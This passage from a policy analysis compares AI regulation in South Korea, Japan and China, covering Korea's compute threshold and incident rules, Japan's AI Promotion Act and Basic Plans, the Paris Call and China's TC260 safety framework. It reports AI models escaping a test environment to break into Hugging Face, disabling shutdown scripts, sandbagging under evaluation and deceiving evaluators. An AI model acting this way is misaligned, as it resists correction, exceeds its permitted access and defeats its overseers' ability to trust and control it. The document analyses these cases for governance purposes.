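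A common rule of thumb shows how high the threshold is. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (one of the trained numbers in a model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). Two of the six produce the model's prediction, and the other four work out how to correct it. Some models use only part of themselves for any given token, so the rule counts only the active parameters:

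training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

LG AI Research documented its EXAONE 4.0 model in 2025. The larger version has 32 billion parameters, all of them active, and LG trained it on about 14 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations

That is 2.7% of the threshold, so LG could have trained the model 37 times over and still owed nothing under Article 32.

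Newer Korean models may be larger, but hardware limits their size. In July 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that domestic developers received state support equivalent to roughly 500 to 735 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*). If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, an optimistic round number, 735 chips would perform about 6.4 × 10²² operations a day and need more than four years to reach 10²⁶. A company can add its own chips, but it would need many times more than 735 to finish in a few months.

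The duty therefore falls mainly on foreign developers. The Act can apply to them because it covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. It also requires some foreign companies to appoint a representative in South Korea.

Many of the leading foreign models may also fall below the threshold. In December 2026 Anthropic stated, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10²⁶ operations. Because developers can build a more capable model with the same amount of computing every year, a threshold that looked cautious when the ministry drafted the decree could miss models as capable as the ones that alarmed Seoul in 2026.

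### What counts as an incident

In August 2026 the ministry was consulting on a draft notice that would set detailed rules for Article 32. Under the draft, a developer would have to report a safety incident within 24 hours of learning of it. It would then have to submit an account of its first response within seven days of that report, and another on causes, damage and prevention within fifteen days of it.

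The draft defines risk as the likelihood and severity of harm to life, physical safety or basic rights. An incident occurs when a failure of the AI, or something similar, causes such harm or seriously endangers the public. The model's behavior does not matter unless harm follows. A lawyer could argue that the July break-in at Hugging Face was an incident because the intruder violated someone's property or privacy. But if a model escaped its test environment and did no damage, the developer would probably have nothing to report.

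California's frontier AI law, which BSA quotes for comparison, lists loss of control over a model as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. The law also lists cases where a model deceives its developer to evade control or monitoring in a way that shows a material increase in catastrophic risk, even if no one is hurt. It excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it. Korea's rules require developers to manage the risks of very large models but do not cover the behaviour that the ministers described in 2024.

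### Small fines, and a year without most of them

The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won, about $21,000, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. Bae estimated that the hardware for a model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos would cost 3.5 trillion won, more than 100,000 times as much. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists failing to appoint a domestic representative, refusing an inspection and disobeying a corrective order among the grounds for a fine. A developer that neglected Article 32 would therefore expect an order to comply, and a fine only if it ignored that order.

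For at least the first year, the ministry is also holding off on most investigations and fines. The US International Trade Administration notes an exception for serious social harm, such as loss of life or human-rights violations. Companies must still obey the law. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties.

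Kyoungsic Min, who represents the privacy professionals' association IAPP in Korea, thinks the difference is small. In IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar no bite*, Min quotes ministry documents that describe the grace period as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The government also renamed the National AI Committee the National AI Strategy Committee, which Min reads as a move from oversight to growth. A new name proves little, but Min's broader point is supported by the grace period and by fines so small that a large developer has more to lose in Korea from bad publicity.

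### Pressure from both sides

BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wants the ministry to postpone the safety notice, arguing that companies should not have to build procedures for rules that may soon change. In March 2026 the ministry set up a group of academics, industry associations and civic organisations to propose reforms to the Act. BSA belongs to the group and expects it to consider whether computing power is still the right measure.

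BSA's best objection concerns companies that modify other people's models. Under the draft, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) counts towards a model's total training computation. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations and a customer adds 0.3 × 10²⁵, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10²⁶, above the threshold. If the other two conditions are met and the change is substantial, the customer takes on every duty under Article 32, including assessment of the original training, which it never saw. The developer, which knows the model best, stays below the threshold and has none of these duties. BSA would limit the customer's duties to the risks that its own changes create. That is fair to the customer, but unless the ministry also extends the developer's duties, nobody will have to examine the rest of the model.

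BSA also wants to limit reportable incidents to concrete harms such as death, serious injury or major property damage. It argues that vague definitions would produce many trivial reports and encourage companies to assess fewer risks. Clearer definitions would help, but this change would make the rules cover loss of control even less, because early warnings often involve no casualties. BSA cites California's reporting deadlines as a model, but California's definition of an incident includes deception that has injured nobody.

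CCIA (2025), an American technology trade group, wants transparency duties to fall on companies that deploy AI, not on those that develop it. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, proposes in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) to drop the compute threshold and have Korea's AI Safety Institute test systems in use. Anthropic's figures strengthen the case against relying on compute alone, but testing only systems in use would miss an unreleased model such as OpenAI's prototype.

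The case for waiting has weakened as other governments have acted. In November 2026, ZDNet Korea reported (*프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*) that New York had begun registering companies ahead of its AI safety law and that Australia was preparing to require risk assessments and incident reports.

Korean critics who want stronger rules are mostly concerned with dangers other than catastrophe. When the Act took effect, Minbyun, an association of human-rights lawyers, and other civic groups complained that it banned no uses of AI. They also objected that its protections for "users" covered the hospitals, banks and public bodies that operate AI systems more than the people those systems are used to assess. Kim Yun-myeong (김윤명, 2024), in *AI 안전을 위한 규제와 거버넌스*, proposed no-fault liability, under which a victim could claim compensation without proving that the company had been careless. Kim also suggested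 shifting the burden of proof, so that the company would have to show it was not at fault. Both changes would give developers a reason to take care, but compensation is a poor remedy for a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

Neither side, then, is pressing the government to write misalignment or loss of control into the Act. The first amendment dealt with other matters. The revised decree that accompanied it in July 2026 covered public procurement of AI products, help for people who have difficulty using AI, and support for start-ups, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026).

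### Where the government does name loss of control

The clearest official statement of the argument is in a non-binding set of national AI ethics principles, which the government adopted on August 21, 2026, as Article 27 of the Act requires. *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (관계부처 합동, 2026) calls for values such as human dignity, fairness and safety in its main text. In an annex, it warns that new risks may appear as AI becomes more autonomous, such as AI that deliberately deceives people, evades human control, or copies and spreads itself regardless of what people intend.

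This responds to the argument as it was made. The July events seem to have had some influence. PyTorchKR's *대한민국 정부가 공개한 '인공지능 윤리원칙'* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, quotes a footnote in the government's background material. The footnote mentions a developer's disclosure that a model went beyond its intended scope during an evaluation and reached outside systems. It names no company, but its description matches OpenAI's account.

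The annex warns about deception and self-copying but proposes few measures against them. Under the heading of controllability, it calls for suppliers to provide ways to check, restrict or stop an AI system where necessary. Elsewhere it calls for them to limit what a system may access, and to be able to detect and respond when it exceeds those limits. These measures are relevant to loss of control, but the tasks listed directly beneath the warning concern misuse, public opinion, infrastructure and information sharing. The annex does not call for tests of whether a model deceives its overseers, or for a level of danger at which development must stop. It also states that it should not be read as adding new duties.

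The AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024, would be a natural place to run such tests. It is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded research body, and Article 12 of the Act gives it a legal basis. Jung (정, 2026) reports in *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* that the institute is building a national system for evaluating AI safety. Jung presents this work as part of a competition to make AI that people can trust and use, which treats safety more as a matter of product quality than of preventing catastrophe.

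The institute's researchers do study the stronger argument. In *유럽연합 인공지능법 범용인공지능모델(GPAI) 실천강령 안내서*, Choi, Song and colleagues (최, 송) translated and explained the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, under which developers of the most capable models must assess the risk of loss of control. The guide gives Korean companies a detailed account of this duty in Korean, but the researchers state that it does not represent any institution's official position.

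In an interview before the institute's second anniversary, its director, Kim Myung-joo, described a different gap. Kim argued that a country that announces a transition to an AI society must give people somewhere to take the new problems they face. Kim also warned that AI risk is only beginning and that people who never use AI will be among the victims. Kim Dong-won reported the remarks in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (김, 2026). The point about people who don't use AI echoes the civic groups' complaint. It would also apply to a catastrophe, but a public response service mainly helps with harms that people can report one at a time.

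### Mythos and the case for Korean models

The government had committed to building Korean AI well before Mythos. Its plan for 2026 to 2028, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (국가인공지능전략위원회·과학기술정보통신부, 2026), aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. None of the plan's twelve strategic fields, which include computing infrastructure, domestic models, deregulation and defence, has safety in its title. A separate state programme, the national foundation model project, supports companies that develop large models with Korean technology.

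In June 2026 the United States restricted exports of several advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos 5. The restriction was brief, but it showed that Washington could cut off a tool that Korean defenders might come to depend on. On July 16 Bae presented a plan for a Korean cybersecurity model at a briefing chaired by President Lee Jae Myung. Bae said AI could easily find and exploit security flaws, "so we need to prepare our defences accordingly". *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) connects the plan to both the hacking threat and the American restriction.

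Developers will fine-tune existing Korean models on security data and examples of software flaws. The government planned to begin using the result in the public sector before the end of 2026 and then consider extending it to private companies.

Seoul followed Anthropic's own warning about misuse in treating Mythos as a cybersecurity problem, but added a concern about access to such models. Bae said that governments would increasingly seek to control frontier models because "They're almost like nuclear weapons". Bae made the comparison to explain why countries without such models would be at the mercy of those that had them, rather than to warn of catastrophe. The government recast the alarm over Mythos as a reason to acquire a model, and the report that Mythos had got onto the internet from an isolated test played no visible part in its plan.

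Ha Jung-woo made the same case on becoming standing vice chairman of the presidential AI strategy council, a minister-level post. Ha, a former head of AI research at Naver Cloud, warned on August 31 that export controls on the best models could return at any time. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) quotes Ha as saying that unequal access "could cause gaps in national capabilities". Ha also wanted to review the foundation model project, because critics questioned how the government was evaluating the models, what it would do with them and whether they could compete. The review would examine whether the project still served its original purpose and how Korea could catch up with the leaders. Ha did not raise misalignment as a problem.

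The government is also creating demand for the models. Its "AI for Everyone" programme will offer citizens free AI services, and companies may use foreign models only for functions that Korean ones can't perform adequately (Bahk, 2026, *AI access is now basic right, presidential policy aide says*). Favouring Korean models makes sense as protection against another export ban, but it doesn't protect against misalignment.

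On September 29 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official documents. Bae used the new term before the National Assembly on October 6 while describing American ambitions, but a ministry official then said that Korea had no plans to adopt it. According to *Korea has no plans to follow US push to replace term AI* (Lee Min-hyung, 2026), the ministry saw little practical benefit in the change. The decision was about vocabulary and did not dismiss the argument that superintelligence would be dangerous. Bae cited the American ambitions as one reason for a new state-backed project to develop a Korean frontier model alongside the existing programme.

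That project could eventually bring a Korean developer under Article 32. In July Bae had estimated that a model in the same class as Mythos would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. At the rate assumed earlier, 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for each chip, that many chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 116 days.

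## Japan's AI Promotion Act, its Basic Plan and the revision of July 2026

Japan also has a general law on AI, but it contains no compute threshold, no deadline for reporting incidents and no fines. Japan's parliament passed it in May 2025, five months after South Korea passed its AI Basic Act. The law leaves most policy to an Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopted in December 2025 and the government revised in July 2026. An official Japanese view of catastrophic risk is therefore more likely to appear in the plan than in the law.

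### A law without penalties

Japan's *AI Promotion Act* (2025) came fully into force on September 1, 2025. Its purpose, under Article 1, is to promote the development and use of AI to improve people's lives and the economy. Under Article 3, Japan should also keep the ability to develop AI itself and make its AI industry more competitive, partly because AI matters for national security.

Article 3 also contains the Act's main statement about harm, which warns that developing or using AI "for wrong purposes or in inappropriate methods" could contribute to crime, leaks of personal information, copyright infringement and other damage to citizens' daily lives and rights. It calls for transparency and other necessary measures in response. Each example involves someone misusing AI or handling it badly. A misaligned system might come under "inappropriate methods" if its developer had trained it carelessly,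 but the Act does not mention this.

Under Article 7, companies should "endeavor" to become more efficient and create new industries by using AI, and they "must cooperate" with the measures that national and local governments take. Universities and citizens need only endeavor to cooperate. But the companies' duty to cooperate has little force, because the Act sets no penalty for refusing and gives the government no express power to issue orders.

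The government can investigate and advise. Under Article 16, it collects information on AI at home and abroad, analyses cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use has infringed people's rights, and considers countermeasures. It can then give companies guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures", which the Act does not define. The AI Strategic Headquarters, which consists of the whole cabinet and is chaired by the prime minister, can also ask private companies for help if it finds this particularly necessary.

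If a Japanese developer discovered that a model it was testing had copied itself to an outside server, and nobody had suffered a loss, the Act would not require it to report this. If officials heard of it anyway, they could ask what happened and advise the company to isolate its tests better. A company that ignored them would be failing to cooperate, but would face no consequence under the Act. In South Korea, the ministry could at least order a developer above the compute threshold to manage its risks, and fine it for disobeying.

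In February 2024 the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's AI project team outlined a stricter bill, which would have required developers of advanced AI to notify and report to the government. The bill that the cabinet sent to the Diet a year later dropped these duties. In *Norms in New Technological Domains*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Hitotsubashi University professor Tagui Ichikawa interprets the party's proposal as an effort less to reduce risks in Japan than to avoid criticism for inadequate laws if advanced AI caused trouble somewhere in the world.

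### The Hiroshima process

Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines that follow international norms, and Japan helped to create the most relevant of those norms. In May 2023 the G7, then chaired by Japan, began the Hiroshima AI Process to discuss the rapid spread of generative AI. By the end of the year, the G7 had produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced systems.

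The code comes closer to the argument about catastrophic risk than the Act does. The dangers it lists for developers to consider include models that copy themselves or train other models, as well as chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

In December 2024 the G7 finalised a questionnaire on how developers apply the code. By March 2026, 25 organisations had published answers, nine of them Japanese companies, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). By contrast, no Japanese company had signed the Seoul commitments by February 2025. Companies that answer the questionnaire describe what they already do, whereas Seoul signatories promise to set limits beyond which they will not develop or deploy a model.

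### Two plans, seven months apart

The cabinet adopted the first plan, the Government of Japan's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), on December 23, 2025. It aims to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world" and laments that Japan uses AI little and invests less in it than some smaller economies do. It covers risk in two short paragraphs. The risks make the public anxious, so the government wants to manage them to make people feel safe enough to try AI.

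The English translation of the revision, the Government of Japan's *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), is dated July 14, 2026. The revision keeps the first plan's aim and sorts risks into the same three groups (technical, social and national security), but most of the examples are new.

| Subject | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical risks | Misjudgements, hallucinations, inappropriate outputs | Large-scale failures caused by chains of malfunctions |
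| Social risks | Bias, criminal use, dependence on AI, privacy, intellectual property, environmental burdens, disinformation | Unclear responsibility, effects on jobs, unauthorised use of faces and voices, copyright, human relationships, dependence on AI |
| National security risks | Cyberattacks | Autonomous cyberattacks, including ones that find unknown flaws |
| Tasks on crime | Cyberattacks and fraud | Cyberattacks, fraud and terrorism, including chemical, biological and nuclear terrorism |
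| Loss of control | Not named | Not named |
| Misalignment | Not named | Not named |

The government gives the rapid spread of AI agents as the main reason for the revision. The first plan had mentioned agents as a promising way to automate business. Six months later, according to the revised plan, they were beginning to run entire operations in industry, government and national security. The government also worried about falling further behind, because the gap between Japan and other growing countries in AI use and private investment had widened by 2025. It had intended to review the plan about once a year, so this revision came early.

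The revision lists "AI creating AI" as an advance, which has become possible because AI can now write software. This is the first step in recursive self-improvement, but the July plan presents it only as a sign of progress, alongside better reasoning and the ability to handle images and sound.

The new technical risk is large-scale failure through chains of malfunctions, in which one system breaks down and causes others to fail. This is different from misalignment. OpenAI's models had not broken down when they entered Hugging Face's systems, so preventing breakdowns would not have stopped them.

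The revision comes closest to addressing loss of control when it discusses technical safeguards and human responsibility. It calls for "control functions" in the design of AI models and for "technical controls such as guardrails". A footnote distinguishes three arrangements: a person takes part in each task, a person designs and monitors a process that AI carries out, or a person uses AI as a tool and keeps the initiative. These are sensible ways of deciding who is accountable, but they all assume that the system will keep to the role people give it, and people who warn about loss of control question that assumption.

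The revision does address one potentially catastrophic risk, terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear materials. But the danger there comes from terrorists, and the plan puts the police first in its response.

The plan's warning about cyberattacks is more ambiguous. It describes an agent that "autonomously discovers system vulnerabilities, constructs attack procedures, and executes and revises them". That is close to what OpenAI's models did, and Hugging Face disclosed its break-in two days after the date on the translation. The warning does not specify who starts the attack, but the plan's list of tasks refers to attacks that "maliciously use AI". The government expected a human attacker with a very capable tool, so it treated the danger of autonomous AI as one of misuse.

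The timing explains why the plan does not mention the Hugging Face break-in, but not why it omits loss of control altogether. Two years earlier, Japan had joined the ministers' statement in Seoul, which named both misalignment and models that evade human oversight. One would expect those concerns to reappear in a list of the risks of agents.

### Defending against AI with AI

Most of the new measures concern cyberattacks. In the first plan, the government told the police to improve their response to AI-related incidents and promised "necessary frameworks" against AI-enabled attacks. The July plan assigns the work to twelve ministries and agencies and builds on a package called Project YATA-Shield, under which the government warns operators of critical infrastructure to strengthen their defences. It begins with leading projects in fields such as finance and then extends them to other fields.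 The government also supports training and checks its own most important systems for flaws.

Officials intend to use "highly capable frontier AI" for these checks. The plan does not name Anthropic's Mythos, but Anthropic took the same approach with that model's selected partners. The government will also urge software suppliers to use such models to look for flaws, and will support the development of AI that can find and correct them.

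Japan needs outside help for this because the strongest models belong to foreign companies. The revision therefore adds a promise of further cooperation with "foreign government agencies, AI developers, and others" on cybersecurity. It also names the American and British AI institutes as partners for exchanging views on evaluation and standards, whereas the first plan referred only to an international network. Japan wants to lead discussions on governing frontier AI and to host an AI summit "at an early date".

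Japan's government shares South Korea's concern about dependence on foreign suppliers. It wants to avoid relying too heavily on any one country or company, and calls its goal open "AI Sovereignty". In response to the cyber threat, it plans to use several models and make others more dependent on Japan, for example for chip materials, equipment and industrial data. South Korea's response in July was mainly to build a national model.

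Repairing software also gives some protection against loss of control, because a model that has escaped a test will find fewer ways into other systems. But it does not make the model less likely to try to enter them. That would require examining how the model behaves before and during its release, which in Japan would be a task for the AI Safety Institute.

### The AI Safety Institute

Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in 2024. In December 2025 it had roughly 30 staff, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). In the first Basic Plan, the government promised to double that number immediately and took Britain's AI Security Institute as its benchmark. The British institute had about 200 staff and an initial budget of about £100 million, or ¥20 billion. Doubling would bring the Japanese institute to about 60 staff,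 less than a third of the British figure. In the revision, the government promises more technical staff and better evaluation facilities but sets no new target.

In 2024 the institute published one guide on what to look for when evaluating AI safety and another on red-teaming. The government has since given it more to do. The first plan called for evaluations of safety, security and "broader appropriateness". The revision adds several tasks:

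- collecting information on how good AI models are at hacking, and evaluating this ability;
- evaluating frontier models in advance, to deter events that threaten national security;
- gathering and sharing reports of AI flaws and incidents from other countries;
- writing guidelines for the safe development and use of agents;
- helping to write international rules and standards.

The second task could include tests of whether a model deceives its overseers or resists shutdown, but the plan does not call for them. Hacking is the only dangerous ability it names for the institute to evaluate. This ability is relevant to loss of control because a model needs it to break out of a closed environment. But a test of hacking skill measures what a model can do when asked, not the "propensity" that also concerned the ministers in Seoul.

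Staffing is a practical obstacle. Ichikawa points out that Japanese civil servants generally hold their jobs for life and that few outside the communications and industry ministries know much about AI. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates AI policy, depends on short-term transfers from those ministries. The institute also needs developers to agree to its tests, because the Act does not oblige anyone to hand over a model.

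The revision may eventually change that. It commits the government to reviewing the AI Act "proactively and continuously" as frontier AI creates more complex and serious risks. It also commits the government to connecting the institute's findings to ministries' rules and guidelines, so that evidence of dangerous behaviour in a model could inform policy.

### "Real social risks" and anxiety about AGI

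Ichikawa's essay, written in 2025 with partial funding from the Japanese government, offers the clearest defence of Japan's light regulation. Its argument depends on a distinction between two types of risk.

"Real social risks" arise when people use a technology in ways that conflict with shared norms such as safety and human rights. Any new technology brings them, and they become visible as it spreads. Governments can respond by issuing guidelines and adjusting the rules for particular fields, as Japan did when it changed its traffic laws for driverless vehicles.

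The other type is anxiety about future AGI, the fear that today's AI will develop into something that threatens humanity's survival. Ichikawa considers this fear specific to AI and typical of the "hype" stage just before a technology spreads through society. It can lead governments to follow the precautionary principle, restricting a technology before anyone has proved it dangerous. Ichikawa argues that Japan has almost no debate about such restrictions because its public does not share the West's anxiety. Ichikawa adds that such restrictions would be hard to pass in the Japanese legal system and, once passed, too rigid to keep up with the technology.

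This comes close to dismissing the argument about catastrophic risk. Ichikawa states it and explains why some societies believe it, but doesn't examine whether misaligned systems would seek power or resist correction. Calling the first type of risk "real" implies that the second is not, without giving a reason.

The Hugging Face break-in fits neither type. It violated another company's security, so it belongs with the real social risks, but its cause, misalignment, was specific to AI. It also happened during testing, before the prototype had spread. A government that waits for problems to appear as a technology spreads would have had no rules in place for it.

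The incident also weakens Ichikawa's case for guidelines. Ichikawa concedes that they mainly reduce unintentional risks at large companies, since small firms may never hear of them and criminals will ignore them. OpenAI is a large company and did not intend the break-in, so this is the kind of risk guidelines should reduce. But Ichikawa thinks guidelines work in Japan because businesses there are used to following the government's lead, and an American developer has less reason to do so. Guidelines are even less likely to prevent the misuse that Anthropic feared from Mythos, because the people misusing it would be criminals.

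Misalignment has now done damage outside a laboratory, so a policy that treats it only as anxiety about the future is out of date. Ichikawa could reply that people stopped the intrusion within days and that human extinction remains a prediction. Both points are true, and it is still useful to separate harms that have happened from a catastrophe that has not. But misalignment is one of the causes on which that prediction depends.

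Some Japanese researchers see the issue differently from Ichikawa and work on alignment directly. The AI Alignment Network, a Japanese non-profit, helped host a technical AI safety conference in Tokyo in April 2024. Such work shows concern among specialists, which is compatible with Ichikawa's claim that the wider public does not share it. Japan's prime minister herself raised loss of control over AI in November 2026, which is harder to reconcile with the essay.

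### The French meeting of November 2026

On November 9, 2026, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi took part online in a meeting on the safety of advanced AI hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France. She said that cutting-edge AI was creating new security challenges, such as loss of control and the use of AI in cyberattacks, according to Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). She argued that countries had to cooperate because the effects cross borders, and she repeated Japan's wish to host an AI summit soon.

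Takaichi thus took up part of the argument by naming a danger that neither Basic Plan mentions and listing it separately from the use of AI in attacks. In Jiji's short account, however, she did not explain how people might lose control or propose a remedy applying to AI systems, such as testing them or ensuring they can be shut down.

The meeting's declaration, the Paris Call, does both. It commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with attention to "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Developers promise ways to shut down the models they control, even during training and internal use, which would cover an unreleased prototype like OpenAI's. The signatories also recognise the value of sharing timely information on "AI control incidents". The declaration sets no common limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French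 safety group, complained that it was too weak, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

Accounts differ on whether Japan signed. *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (Ziegler, 2026), an article on a German news site about Japan, reported that Takaichi had called for more safety but had not signed the closing document. The list of governments in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) supports this. It names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, but not Japan.

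But the Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine.

The Dutch list is probably more up to date than the Canadian one. The Dutch government published it on the morning of November 10, after the Canadian page's last change, and according to the Canadian page the declaration was still open to new endorsements. The wording also supports this, because the Dutch copy includes "verification" among the urgent priorities, as does the host's own text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Canadian copy does not.

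There is some evidence against this reading. Stanciuc still counted six governments on the evening of November 10. The Dutch list also omits Sakana AI, a Tokyo developer listed as a signatory in both the Canadian list and Stanciuc's article, so it is not simply the earlier list with names added. Japan probably did sign, perhaps slightly later than the first six, but a statement from Tokyo would be better evidence than either list. Jiji Press reported neither a signature nor a refusal, and the official texts give no reason why Japan might have declined.

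China and South Korea are on neither list. The United States also did not sign, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. China's absence is consistent with its decision not to join the ministers' statement in Seoul. South Korea's absence is more surprising, since the declaration cites the company commitments from the summit South Korea co-chaired, and South Korea had warned about AI that evades human control in its ethics principles in August. But without a stated reason, a missing signature is weak evidence that China or South Korea rejects the argument.

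If Japan did sign, it committed to more than it can enforce under its 2025 Act. The declaration commits signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" under the oversight of national authorities, with credible independent evaluation. Under the Act, Japanese authorities can write standards and advise companies to follow them, but cannot penalise a developer that refuses. To enforce such standards, the government would need to add binding duties through the review of the Act that it promised in July, or find the powers in other laws.

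## China's AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

China's fullest official account of AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published version 1.0 in September 2024 and has issued a new version every September since. Like Japan's Basic Plan, the framework imposes no legal duties on companies. Unlike either Japanese plan, all three versions of the framework mention loss of control.

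### One danger in three versions

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists loss of control last among 26 risks. The committee put it under "ethical risks" and wrote that AI might in future acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to "seize control from humans". Seeking resources and power are standard examples of instrumental convergence, but TC260 did not explain why an AI system would do either. It also included self-awareness, which the usual argument doesn't need because a system could resist shutdown without being conscious.

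The 2025 version added a trigger: AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before gathering resources and copying itself, The Straits Times reported. This resembles an intelligence explosion. TC260 also adopted a new governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". For "extreme situations", it suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control", according to Sheehan and Singer's 2025 Carnegie Endowment analysis, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*.

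In the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 writes that AI already shows a "self-accelerating trend" (自加速态势) as models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It says people need to be alert to whether the speed and direction of this development will go beyond what they can foresee and control.

| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
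|---|---|---|---|
| What might happen | AI acquires resources, copies itself and tries to take control from people | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | Self-improving AI develops faster than people can foresee or control |
| When | In the future | In the future | The self-improvement has begun; the loss of control may follow |
| Principle | None specific to loss of control | "Preventing loss of control" | The same, naming agents whose behaviour escapes control |
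| Main remedy | Emergency controls for AI in key sectors | Circuit breakers, one-click control, final decisions by humans | Laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response |

Version 3.0 also describes misbehaviour by existing models. It lists "behaviour deviating from expectations", alongside hallucination, as an inherent risk of models. To complete a task or reach a goal, a model may break rules, obtain permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get round safeguards. It may even deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions. The 2024 version did not explain, as this one does, that a model breaks rules because doing so helps it finish its task.

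TC260 supports the point with three kinds of incident that it attributes to industry reports. Some models edited or disabled the shutdown script and kept working after being ordered to shut down. Some detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Others tried to raise their scores by using flaws in a test environment to break out and enter real outside systems. TC260 names no company, but the last example matches OpenAI's account of the July break-in at Hugging Face.

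Another passage describes an agent that has a legitimate task but oversteps the rules, forms the intention to launch a cyberattack and carries it out by itself. Japan's July plan also described an agent able to plan and execute attacks, but its remedies assumed a malicious human user. TC260 treats malicious use separately, as a problem of attackers gaining new abilities.

In the framework's general principles, TC260 promised in 2024 to act promptly on risks to national security, the public interest and individuals' rights. By 2026 it had extended this list to include risks to "human survival and development" and added a call to study shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

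Version 3.0 takes up the argument about catastrophic risk in nearly its original form. It names the AI system as the source of danger, explains why a system might evade human control, and acknowledges that human survival could be at stake. But the paragraph that mentions catastrophic risk also calls innovation and development the "first priority", much as the 2024 version did. TC260 proposes to study norms for catastrophic risks but does not yet suggest any limit on development.

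### Who writes the framework and what force it has

TC260 works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator. For version 3.0 it drew on the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the CAC's technical centres, research institutes and companies, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement on the state news agency's site. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors to version 2.0. The framework thus represents the shared view of a regulator and the experts and companies around it, so it is better evidence of official thinking than one scientist's warning.

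Companies have no legal duty to follow the framework. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, described it on state television as a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies. In the same interview, carried by 杭州网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen also argued that companies that follow the framework will earn more trust from users. In the English excerpts, published by China Daily as *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen rejects a fixed balance between safety and innovation and favors matching precautions to the risks that developers discover as they go.

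The framework matters because the CAC has issued few new binding laws. After its rules on generative AI, the CAC regulated more slowly and kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates to the framework, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

A recommendation in the framework can still become a requirement, usually through a technical standard, as happened with the labelling of AI-generated content. In version 1.0, published in September 2024, TC260 called for standards on both visible labels and labels hidden in the file. In January 2025, it published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out the framework. Sheehan and Singer report that some of the labelling standards were in effect by October 2025.

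TC260 has begun to do the same with a system for grading risk. Version 2.0 introduced five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The grade depends on where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard. Grading by intelligence could matter for catastrophic risk, because it would let regulators treat a very capable model more strictly even if its current use were harmless. South Korea's compute threshold has a similar purpose but depends only on the size of the training run.

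Standards gain force when regulators use them to decide which products may go on sale. According to the China Media Project, a public chatbot's model must pass the CAC's standards before the CAC registers the chatbot. A failed test can therefore keep a product off the market, even though no law sets out the test questions.

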